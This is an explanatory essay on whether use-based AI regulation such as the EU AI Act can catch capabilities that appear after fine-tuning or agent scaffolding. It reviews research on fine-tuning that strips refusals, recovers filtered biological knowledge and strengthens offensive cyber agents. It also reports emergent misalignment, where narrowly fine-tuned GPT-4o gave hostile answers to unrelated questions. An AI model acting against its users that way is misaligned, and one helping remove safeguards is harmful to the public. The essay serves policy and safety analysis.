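# Can use-case regulation catch AI capabilities that appear only after fine-tuning or agent scaffolding?

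## What does it mean to regulate AI by its use, and how does a model change after release?

Use-case regulation sets legal duties for artificial intelligence (AI) according to what people use a system for. Software that ranks job applicants may carry heavy duties under such a law while software that recommends films carries almost none, even if both use the same technology. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, the EU institutions signed the final text in June 2024, and its duties take effect in stages, some of them only in August 2028. A large part of the Act sorts AI by use, but its chapter on general-purpose AI models works differently.

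Sorting products by use works best when their abilities stay roughly the same after they are sold. A large AI model's abilities can change after release because other people can train it further, connect it to tools, or write software that lets it work through a long task with little supervision. Some of these changes produce abilities that the original developer did not plan or test for.

### Models, systems and agents

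A model is a trained neural network. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network turns inputs into useful outputs. A system is the product that someone builds on the model, including its interface, tools and instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which joins several models to a chat window, web access and other components.

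EU law also distinguishes AI models from AI systems. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles. The Act defines general-purpose models but not "AI model" itself, according to JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI*, so lawyers have to work out a rough definition from the recital.

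Companies can exploit the distinction between a model and a system. When regulators objected to the US company Clearview AI's facial recognition product, the company answered that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database of face data. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) cites the case as an example of how unsettled the terms are. Clearview kept operating in most of the US but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mainly because privacy laws differed.

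An AI agent is a system in which a model takes actions through tools, over many steps, to reach a goal. The scaffold is the software that passes the model's output to a tool such as a web browser or command line, returns the results, stores notes and starts the next step. It does not alter the model's weights. The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will usually count as a system because it has some form of interface, so the rules for both models and systems apply. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

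### One model and three companies

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a convenient example to follow. Developers first pretrain a model by running enormous quantities of data through a network so that it acquires general knowledge. For K2.5, Moonshot continued pretraining an earlier model, Kimi K2, on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text and images), according to Kimi's launch announcement. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller body of data or a set of tasks, which changes its weights again. One fine-tuning method, reinforcement learning, rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

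Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026 through its own app and an API (an application programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model). At the same time, it put the weights on the hosting site Hugging Face for anyone to download. Inside its own app, Moonshot controls the weights, the tools, the standing instructions and who may have an account.

Cursor, a company that sells coding software, built its model Composer 2 from K2.5, and Moonshot supplied nothing beyond that starting model. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training. Cursor first continued the pretraining on mostly code, then briefly fine-tuned the model on coding tasks. Next, it used reinforcement learning on a large set of programming problems. The model made several attempts at each problem, and the training software scored the attempts and updated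 all the weights accordingly. During this stage the model had the same tools as in the finished product, so it could edit files, run commands, and search both a codebase and the web. Cursor also writes the system message, the standing instructions that accompany each request.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs its own copy of the same release, K2.5, and its engineers have built agents on it (Chen, Flansburg and colleagues, *Powering the agents*). One agent looks for security flaws in Cloudflare's code. It processes more than 7 billion tokens a day and has found more than 15 confirmed issues in a single codebase. *Powering the agents* mentions special software for serving the model faster but no further training, so the agent seems to consist of Moonshot's released weights and Cloudflare's scaffold. The agent could presumably also look for flaws in other people's code.

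| Product | Who sets the weights | Who chooses tools and standing instructions | Who can grant or end access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi app | Moonshot | Moonshot | Moonshot |
| Cursor's Composer 2 | Cursor, starting from Moonshot's | Cursor | Cursor |
| Cloudflare's security agent | Moonshot | Cloudflare | Cloudflare |

Moonshot is the upstream developer here, and Cursor and Cloudflare are downstream developers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses "downstream" for anyone who modifies another actor's model by fine-tuning, scaffolding or other means. These developers range from individuals to multinationals, and there are many of them. Hugging Face alone reportedly hosted over 900,000 models when the paper was written, many of them apparently modified versions of existing ones. A downstream developer may know little about how the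 original model was developed, and an upstream developer is unlikely to predict every modification.

### Release through an interface, and release of the weights

There are many degrees of openness, but the boundary that matters most for later changes is whether outsiders get the weights.

If a developer offers a model only through an API, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Outsiders can still build scaffolds around the model, and some developers let customers fine-tune it through the API, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. But the developer can monitor what customers do, fix a fault for everyone at once, stop offering fine-tuning, or withdraw the model.

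A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of this control. Anyone with a copy can run the model, retrain it, share it and remove its safeguards much more easily than in a closed model. Hugging Face can take down a page, which will stop many casual users, but it cannot reach the copies people have already made. The *International AI Safety Report* therefore classes such releases as irreversible. But publishing the weights also lets researchers study the model, small organisations adapt it to neglected languages, and hospitals keep patients' data on their own machines. "Open-weight" describes most of these models better than "open source", which suggests that everything is public. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry, for instance, records downloadable weights but no training code.

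Moonshot keeps one form of control over its models through the licence, but it is weak. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the condition that Moonshot added to a standard permissive licence for Kimi K2. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K2". This condition only requires credit, so a downstream developer can meet it without testing anything. Every existing copy of K2.5 also still works, even though Moonshot published the weights of the much larger Kimi K3 in July 2026.

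It can even be hard to tell which model a product is built on. Cursor's launch post for Composer 2, on March 19, 2026, did not identify Moonshot's Kimi as the starting point, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. After reports of the link had spread, Moonshot confirmed it in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. The statement said Cursor had access through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. Even with this agreement in place, a regulator who had only the launch post would not have known which upstream developer to contact.

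### Uses, models and companies

A law on AI needs something to attach its duties to, and the current debate is mostly about three candidates.

Use-case regulation sets rules for what people do with an AI system. Article 5 of the AI Act, for example, prohibits harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, whichever model the system uses.

Under model-based regulation, duties depend on properties of the model itself, such as its capabilities or the amount of computation used to train it. For example, Article 51 of the AI Act sets out when a general-purpose model is classified as having "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The developer must then evaluate the model and protect it against theft and attack. The European Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in this classification.

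Entity-based regulation targets the company. US financial regulation is partly entity-based, since many institutions face different requirements depending on their size. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a similar approach for AI, using the example of a law that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

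### Why rules on use appeal, and where they run into difficulty

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to turn down loan applications, and the system treats some group of applicants unfairly. The harm occurs at the bank. Applicants know they were refused, so they can complain, and the banking supervisor already has staff who understand lending. The engineers who trained the underlying model probably know much less about lending; Williams and colleagues argue that upstream developers in general tend to lack sector-specific knowledge. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan, who do not want use-based rules to be the first resort for the most advanced AI, accept that impact assessments for loan or insurance decisions could be reasonable. Advocates of use-based rules also argue that they leave developers free to experiment.

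A further advantage of regulating AI by its use is that a rule can still apply when a model changes after release. A rule on lending software covers all lending software, so it still holds if a bank replaces its model with a fine-tuned one or an agent. Use-case regulation may therefore work fairly well when a new capability serves a use that is already on the list.

Regulating by use is difficult because lawmakers write the list of regulated uses before the capabilities exist. The first draft of the AI Act, for example, is nearly five years older than Kimi K2.5. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that legislators would have to identify the major risks of each use up front, and that many future uses will be hard to foresee, especially for generalists with little time for the subject. Developers cannot simply tell them what to expect, because new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and tests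 before release are an unreliable guide to what happens afterwards. Lawmakers can add to the list later, but only after somebody notices the new use. Some dangerous abilities also appear without a new use, in a product that people bought for something harmless.

### What it takes to catch a capability

For a law to catch a capability that appears only after release, it is not enough that the text could be read to cover it. Five conditions have to hold together:

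1. The harm falls within the rule.
2. The change to the model or system triggers a duty, such as a fresh assessment.
3. An identifiable person or company bears that duty.
4. Someone would find out about the capability, or about the change that produced it.
5. All of this happens before serious harm.

The timing requirement separates this kind of regulation from much of ordinary criminal law. Fraud is illegal with or without AI, but the police usually learn of it from victims, after the harm has occurred.

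Suppose a law lists hiring, lending and policing as risky uses. A small firm that sells bookkeeping software to shops downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on thousands of old letters to write payment reminders in each shopkeeper's voice. Later the firm adds a scaffold that lets the model look up customers online and email them. The firm has unintentionally built an agent that is extremely good at impersonating a particular person and getting money out of strangers. A dishonest employee at one of the shops then uses it to defraud pensioners.

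Bookkeeping is not on the list, so the law does not apply. Even if lawmakers had included payment reminders, the firm could add the email tool without an assessment if the law required one only when a product first goes on sale. If the law did require a new assessment, it would have to be clear who must do it: the firm, the shop, or the developer of the original model, which has never heard of the firm. If the firm were responsible, it would check that the reminders state the right amounts, but it would have no particular reason to test for impersonation. The original developer would not see the problem either, because the model runs on the firm's own server. The capability would become known when the pensioners complained to their banks, after the money had gone.

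## What can fine-tuning add to a released model?

In experiments, the effect of fine-tuning has ranged from almost none to large, depending on the model, the data and how much training the original developer had already done. A few thousand old letters may or may not be enough to turn the bookkeeping firm's model into an impersonator, which the firm never intended to build.

People use "fine-tuning made it more dangerous" to describe three different effects, which causes some of the confusion. Fine-tuning may give a model new knowledge or a new skill, such as facts about viruses that its developer kept out of the training data. It may also bring out a latent ability, which exists in the model's weights but does not show in normal use. It can also weaken the model's safety behaviour, often at little cost, so that the model answers dangerous requests it used to refuse. None of these effects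 requires bad intent. Williams and colleagues point out that a downstream developer can improve a model for a legitimate purpose and still make it more useful for causing harm.

The compute needed for each effect also matters because, under the European Commission's indicative test, a modifier becomes a model provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

### Measuring gains in training compute

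Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, studied what people could add to a model after training. The published results were hard to compare, since ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a general knowledge quiz may represent very different amounts of progress. The researchers therefore converted each improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the original training compute to get the same improvement.

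The compute-equivalent gain from fine-tuning is how many times more training compute a model would need to reach the same test score without fine-tuning. For example, if matching a fine-tuned model's score would take an estimated five times the compute used to train the original model, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues worked entirely from other people's results, which often allowed only a lower bound on the gain from fine-tuning. Minerva, for example, is a version of Google's language model PaLM fine-tuned on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers, which were cleaned in a way that preserved the mathematical notation. On two hard benchmarks, the Minerva with 8 billion parameters (weights) beat the original PaLM with 540 billion. Training the 540-billion-parameter PaLM had taken about 67 times as much compute as training the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, so the gain from fine-tuning was equivalent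 to more than a 67-fold increase in training compute. On two easier benchmarks, a 62-billion-parameter Minerva fell slightly short of the largest PaLM, so the gain there was less than 9-fold.

These are the estimates for the methods that mainly consist of fine-tuning on better data:

| What the model was fine-tuned on | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute used, as a share of original training |
|---|---|---|
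| Carefully cleaned scientific papers | Over 67 on mathematics benchmarks, about 5 on broader science ones | About 10% |
| A larger model's detailed explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% |
| Human demonstrations and ratings of answers | Over 3,900 at following instructions, over 130 on some other language tasks, none on many | About 0.3% |
| Coding puzzles that the model wrote and solved itself | Over 22 on a coding benchmark | About 0.04% |

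Across all the techniques reviewed, including tools and scaffolds, fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. The highest figure in the table is well below a third.

The estimates of gains need more caution than those of costs. Davidson and colleagues call the figure of 3,900 overly optimistic because human judges were scoring exactly what the training had optimised. A ratio can also be very high because extra training compute does little for that particular test, rather than because fine-tuning did a lot. The largest PaLM was also trained on too little text for its size, which inflates the estimated gain of any model that beats it. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple trend line to the Minerva results, they estimated a gain from fine-tuning of 1,700 on one mathematics benchmark, but they found some of the estimates produced this way implausibly high.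 Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the 2023 review for the claim that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in training compute. They presumably have the Minerva figures in mind, so the claim probably deserves less weight than it seems to carry.

The models that downstream developers start from have also changed since 2023. Many of these comparisons used GPT-3 and PaLM, which were close to raw pretrained models, so almost any sensible fine-tuning helped them. Developers now do much more fine-tuning before release. Goemans and colleagues date the shift to late 2024, when the rise of reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) made training after pretraining increasingly important and expensive. A downstream developer today will therefore find fewer easy gains, and may spend much more than 1% to get the harder ones, as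 Cursor's mix of continued pretraining and reinforcement learning for Composer 2 suggests.

### A worst-case test by the developer

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous fine-tuning could make the larger one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. That budget is certainly more than the bookkeeping firm would spend, but because it is given in dollars, it cannot be converted directly into a share of the original training compute.

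For biology, Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning on specialist questions and gave the model a web browser. Its scores rose substantially on many benchmarks, but much of the rise had little to do with new knowledge. They attribute most of it to the model no longer refusing questions and to its use of the browser. On one set of long written questions, for example, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned model remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though part of the training targeted that skill.

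The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. The two scored about the same on a separate set of tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk.

Cybersecurity training achieved less. It used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. Performance on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attack takes a long chain of steps, every model scored zero without hints. Most failures were mundane mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools or giving up on promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in general agentic work, so a few hundred more puzzles added little.

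OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI was judging its own product, and the group's conclusion contributed to the decision to release it.

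The study probably also underestimates the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small and their scaffolds simple, and that further pretraining on documents removed from the original data might have added more capability. They also warn that even small open-weight models might reach the "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace. Their result is good evidence about gpt-oss in 2025, but much weaker evidence about models released since.

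### Latent ability or new knowledge?

A higher score after fine-tuning can mean either that the model learned something new or that it began to use an ability it already had. One way to tell is to look at how quickly the ability appears and what data it was trained on. If the ability appears after a handful of updates on barely related examples, the model almost certainly had it before.

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) applies this test to mathematical reasoning. The models had learned to reason from repeated solutions, but a later round of training broke the habit. When left to answer freely, they no longer reasoned first and solved about a third of the problems or fewer. The researchers decided beforehand that they would consider the reasoning suppressed rather than lost if five weight updates closed three-quarters of the gap. A few updates of training on how to reason brought it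 back, so they concluded that it had only been suppressed. Because training on mathematics might simply have taught the models more mathematics, the researchers also used examples that showed the format of reasoning with almost no mathematics.

Five updates take so little compute that they would never trigger a legal threshold based on compute, however much they changed the model's performance. But a latent ability is already present at release, so the original developer has at least some chance of finding it through good elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do. Elicitation at that stage can't reveal knowledge that someone else adds later.

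### Putting back what the developer left out

Some developers try to keep a model from ever learning about a sensitive subject, so that fine-tuning has no dangerous latent ability to recover. They do this by removing documents on the subject from the pretraining data. This approach is attractive for models with published weights because the safeguard does not depend on software that a downstream developer can remove.

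O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested data filtering by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Models trained on the filtered data did much worse on questions about biology that might be relevant to weapons, with no noticeable loss of general ability.

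They then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, so a well-meaning downstream developer is unlikely to restore it by accident.

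This attack, though, used only 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many, and suggest that the real obstacle may be getting good data, since the research dataset they used, together with its tests, had cost over $200,000 to make. They also found that a filtered model could still use the missing information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool.

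Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) are less impressed by the same result. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they calculate that an attacker who already had suitable data could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* with less than $100 of computing.

Their own study concerns models trained on protein sequences rather than ordinary text. Such models can predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers of biological models often leave viral data out of training as a precaution. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) compares a version of Evo 2 before and after fine-tuning on such viruses. In a separate study, Black and colleagues found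 that such fine-tuning improved some of Evo 2's sensitive capabilities. But as Maiwald and colleagues note, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed if its original training data had included these viruses, so it is hard to say how much of the lost capability fine-tuning restored.

Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training models with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Each model saw about 315 billion tokens. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins and left performance on other proteins mostly unchanged, and the effect was greater in larger models. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. The largest model needed the most compute for this, between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations). That costs less than $80 and is under half of one per cent of the compute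 used in the model's original training.

Another of their experiments comes closer to showing an unforeseen gain. They fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations, using only proteins that did not come from viruses. Its predictions for viral proteins also improved, closing 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model improved with the same training too, so a difference remained. A company with no viral data and no interest in viruses could have recovered part of an ability that the filter was meant to prevent.

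It is uncertain how far this applies to the largest language models. Recovery took more resources as model size increased, and Maiwald and colleagues think this might become a serious obstacle for much larger models. Viral protein sequences are also mostly public, unlike some other dangerous data. Much also depends on how strict the filter is. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no resulting weakness in biology when they compared gpt-oss with a similar model trained without this filtering.

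### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

All these studies tested for changes in how a model handled the subject of its fine-tuning or something close to it. In 2025 Betley and colleagues described a stranger effect, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without telling the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or violence. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, and the original model did not.

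The researchers then kept the insecure code but had the user in the examples ask for it for a computer security class, and the broad change did not appear. The model seems to have learned something more general than bad programming, perhaps a disposition to act against the user. But the effect varied between models, and even the affected ones often behaved normally.

Emergent misalignment is relevant here, even though it does not make a model more capable, because an ordinary downstream developer might assemble a dataset as small as 6,000 examples, and because the damage can appear well outside the product's purpose. A company that fine-tunes a coding assistant has no more reason to test for that damage than the bookkeeping firm had to test for impersonation.

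### From test scores to harm

Nearly all of this evidence comes from benchmarks, which measure performance rather than actual harm. Maiwald and colleagues, who measured performance on viral proteins, state that there is not yet an accepted way to convert such a measurement into a level of biological risk. Someone trying to cause biological harm would also have to work with physical materials in a laboratory, and that work can fail.

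*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps with that part. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

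In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, the study's main outcome, compared with 6.6% in the group without. The difference was well within chance. The models belonged to a generation that could outperform experts on written biology benchmarks, but in the laboratory they often gave novices the wrong DNA sequences or reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

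AI may still have helped. People with AI did somewhat better in four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps. Hong and colleagues' best estimate from the pooled results was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Forecasters had expected completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

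The trial also does not show what fine-tuning would add, because it tested general-purpose models from mid-2025 that nobody had fine-tuned to help with the tasks. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems with specialised biological training that make far fewer errors in sequence analysis and protocols. They advise against using their result to estimate the worst case or the effect of adding further tools and scaffolding to a model.

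## What can scaffolds, tools and extra inference compute add?

A downstream developer can also add capabilities to a model without changing its weights, by giving it tools, a scaffold or more computing time. In one test, tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a set of security exercises from almost nothing to 71%. In another, replacing one good scaffold with a different one made no measurable difference. The most useful evidence comes from studies that keep the model the same and change only its tools, scaffold or computing time.

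### From answering questions to completing tasks

A language model takes in text and produces text. If someone asks it why an online shop's checkout page keeps failing, it can suggest likely causes, but it cannot open the shop's code and look. A scaffold makes that possible with a loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task, some standing instructions and a list of available tools, such as a file reader or a command line.
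2. The model produces a request in an agreed format, for example to open a particular file.
3. The scaffold runs the request and adds the result to the text that the model receives next.
4. The model produces another request in light of that result. The cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the budget runs out.

Researchers call this simple loop ReAct. Some more elaborate scaffolds build on it by having the model write a plan before it uses any tools. Most need some form of memory, because a long task produces more text than a model can take in at once. The scaffold may drop the oldest results or have the model keep a to-do list. It may also check the work, for instance by running the shop's automated tests after each change.

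A scaffold can also divide work among several copies of a model. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, describes a scaffold called Triframe. Before every action, one copy of the model advises on strategy, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Triframe carries out only the highest-rated action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a single main loop that can start helpers to search through code or plan the next steps.

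The bookkeeping firm's email tool needs only the simple loop, which lets the model read a stranger's reply and write again.

### Inference, systems and assets

Goemans and colleagues use "non-model gains" to mean improvements that come from neither pretraining nor the standard training after it, and they divide these gains into three types.

Inference gain comes from using more computation when the model runs. The model can reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best. In one example, a model with only 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by repeatedly combining its own attempts into better ones. In another, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

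Systems gain comes from what developers build around the model, such as tools, elaborate prompts and scaffolds. Goemans and colleagues' main example is Big Sleep, a Google agent that looks for security flaws. They also mention the scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code for a 2025 espionage campaign. They think most products built on a model do not extend its abilities, because ordinary tools and prompts are now common.

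Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer did not have, such as classified data, undisclosed software flaws or specialised hardware. For example, a government might connect a model to its own weapons research. Goemans and colleagues admit that this gain is very hard to estimate because outsiders cannot get the assets to test it.

For regulation, it is better to keep fine-tuning for a narrow purpose separate from scaffolding, although some people count such fine-tuning as a systems gain too. Building a scaffold uses no training compute, so it does not trigger the Commission's one-third test.

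### The same model with and without tools

One of the clearest comparisons comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used software. In 2024, Meta published a set of small practice programs containing deliberate flaws and concluded that language models were poor at finding them. Project Zero's Glazunov and Brand (2024) thought the test was unrealistic because the model had to answer as soon as it was shown a program, with no chance to reason in writing or try anything out.

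They built a scaffold called Naptime, which let a model browse the code, run small calculations, watch the program as it ran and have its answer checked automatically. They then tested the same models under both conditions, allowing either one attempt or several. These are the scores on one of the two groups of exercises, where 1.00 is perfect:

| Model | No tools, 1 attempt | No tools, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
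|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Tools helped GPT-4 Turbo far more than repeated attempts did. It scored 0.71 in a single attempt with tools but only 0.20 in twenty attempts without them, and all the successes in those twenty were partial solutions. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the tools. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a minimum level of ability before it can use a complicated scaffold, because it must chain several tool calls without a mistake.

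GPT-4 Turbo's score jumped partly because the original test was restrictive. On the other group of exercises, the difference was much smaller: one attempt scored 0.36 with Naptime and 0.32 without it, once the researchers had made crashes easier to detect in both conditions. Prompt wording also affected the results. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over twenty attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72 when the researchers added a sentence spelling out the task, so a tester who used only the original prompt would have badly underestimated the model.

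Naptime became Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind. Google Project Zero (2024) describes its first real find, in the database program SQLite. The team gave the agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related unfixed problems. It found a flaw that an attacker could probably have exploited, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it had appeared in an official release. The team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable flaw of this type in widely used software.

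Existing automated tests had missed the flaw, and so did 150 processor-hours of fuzzing, which bombards a program with varied inputs until something breaks. The team still called its results highly experimental and thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably do at least as well. It also didn't test how Gemini would have done on SQLite without the scaffold, so the result doesn't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025) reports Google's July 2025 announcement that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw before attackers could use it.

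### What less than $36 of computing can buy

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked what someone with very few engineers and very little computing power could do. They used an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters, an existing scaffold and eight hours on a single high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36. They allowed no help from human experts or stronger models.

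Within this budget they tried five ways to improve the agent:

- let it attempt each task several times
- allow more steps per attempt
- have the model rewrite its own prompt after each failure
- fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts
- have the model redesign the scaffold's workflow

Only the fourth method changes the model's weights. The test used 36 capture-the-flag puzzles from a competition for high school students. The starting agent solved 58% of them on a single attempt. The best method, rewriting the prompt after each failure, raised that rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%, and needs only one extra call to the model per attempt.

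The comparison is partly between one attempt and several. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In practice the benefit tapers off, because some problems are beyond the model however often it tries. Repetition also helps only if someone can tell which attempt worked. In hacking, success is usually obvious, and Wei and colleagues argue that this makes security unusually well suited to this kind of improvement.

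The target must also allow repeated attempts. An attacker can study a copy of a program on a private computer as often as needed, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. If the target limits attempts, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand. Fine-tuning on just 33 successful attempts improved the agent's performance on new puzzles, and the model also designed better workflows for itself, but these methods achieved less for the computing they used. A 40% improvement on high school puzzles may also be weak evidence of how the agent would perform against a well-defended company.

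Extra inference compute may help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared the two by cost, using capture-the-flag challenges for attack and investigations of security logs for defence. Success at the attack tasks kept rising as spending increased, but in the defensive tasks the strongest models came close to their best performance within about 20 tool calls.

### Comparing one scaffold with another

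Almost every serious product already has a scaffold, so for most downstream developers the practical question is how much a better one adds. Software engineering has the most data. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can repair 500 real faults in open-source programs. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) collects results for models run with more than one scaffold. Claude 3.7's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold, and GPT-4o's from 23% to 33.2%. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for one version of its R1 model, which scored only 33% with the tools used by Epoch AI, the research group that published the analysis. Some models often failed to call those tools correctly, so a low score could reflect a poor match between model and scaffold.

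Scores for newer models still vary with the scaffold. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports differences of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier relative of K2.5, with the largest effect on weaker models. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together and re-ran key models. Their scores improved significantly, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI is a specialist evaluator and was already trying to measure the models fairly when it produced the earlier, lower scores.

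METR, by contrast, found no clear evidence that commercial coding agents do better than its own general-purpose scaffolds. It compared them by the model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and plain ReAct, and GPT-5 in both OpenAI's Codex and Triframe. It then repeatedly resampled the results to see how far chance could explain them. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about equal. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so if anything it was slightly worse. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code also barely changed the outcome.

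Commercial scaffolds may have been at a disadvantage in this test because their makers design them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. METR also did not test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had tuned for Codex, though it doubted that using that version would more than double the time horizon. Still, METR's result is compatible with Project Zero's. Giving a reasonable scaffold to a model that had no tools can greatly improve its performance, while refining a scaffold that already works may add much less.

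The main evidence against that account comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was plain ReAct, another wrote a full plan before acting, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. Starace predicted in advance that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold, but on the harder questions the accuracy gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, larger than for the two weaker Claude models. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points. More elaborate scaffolds did not always cost more. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the plan-first scaffold was the cheapest combination and the most accurate on the harder questions.

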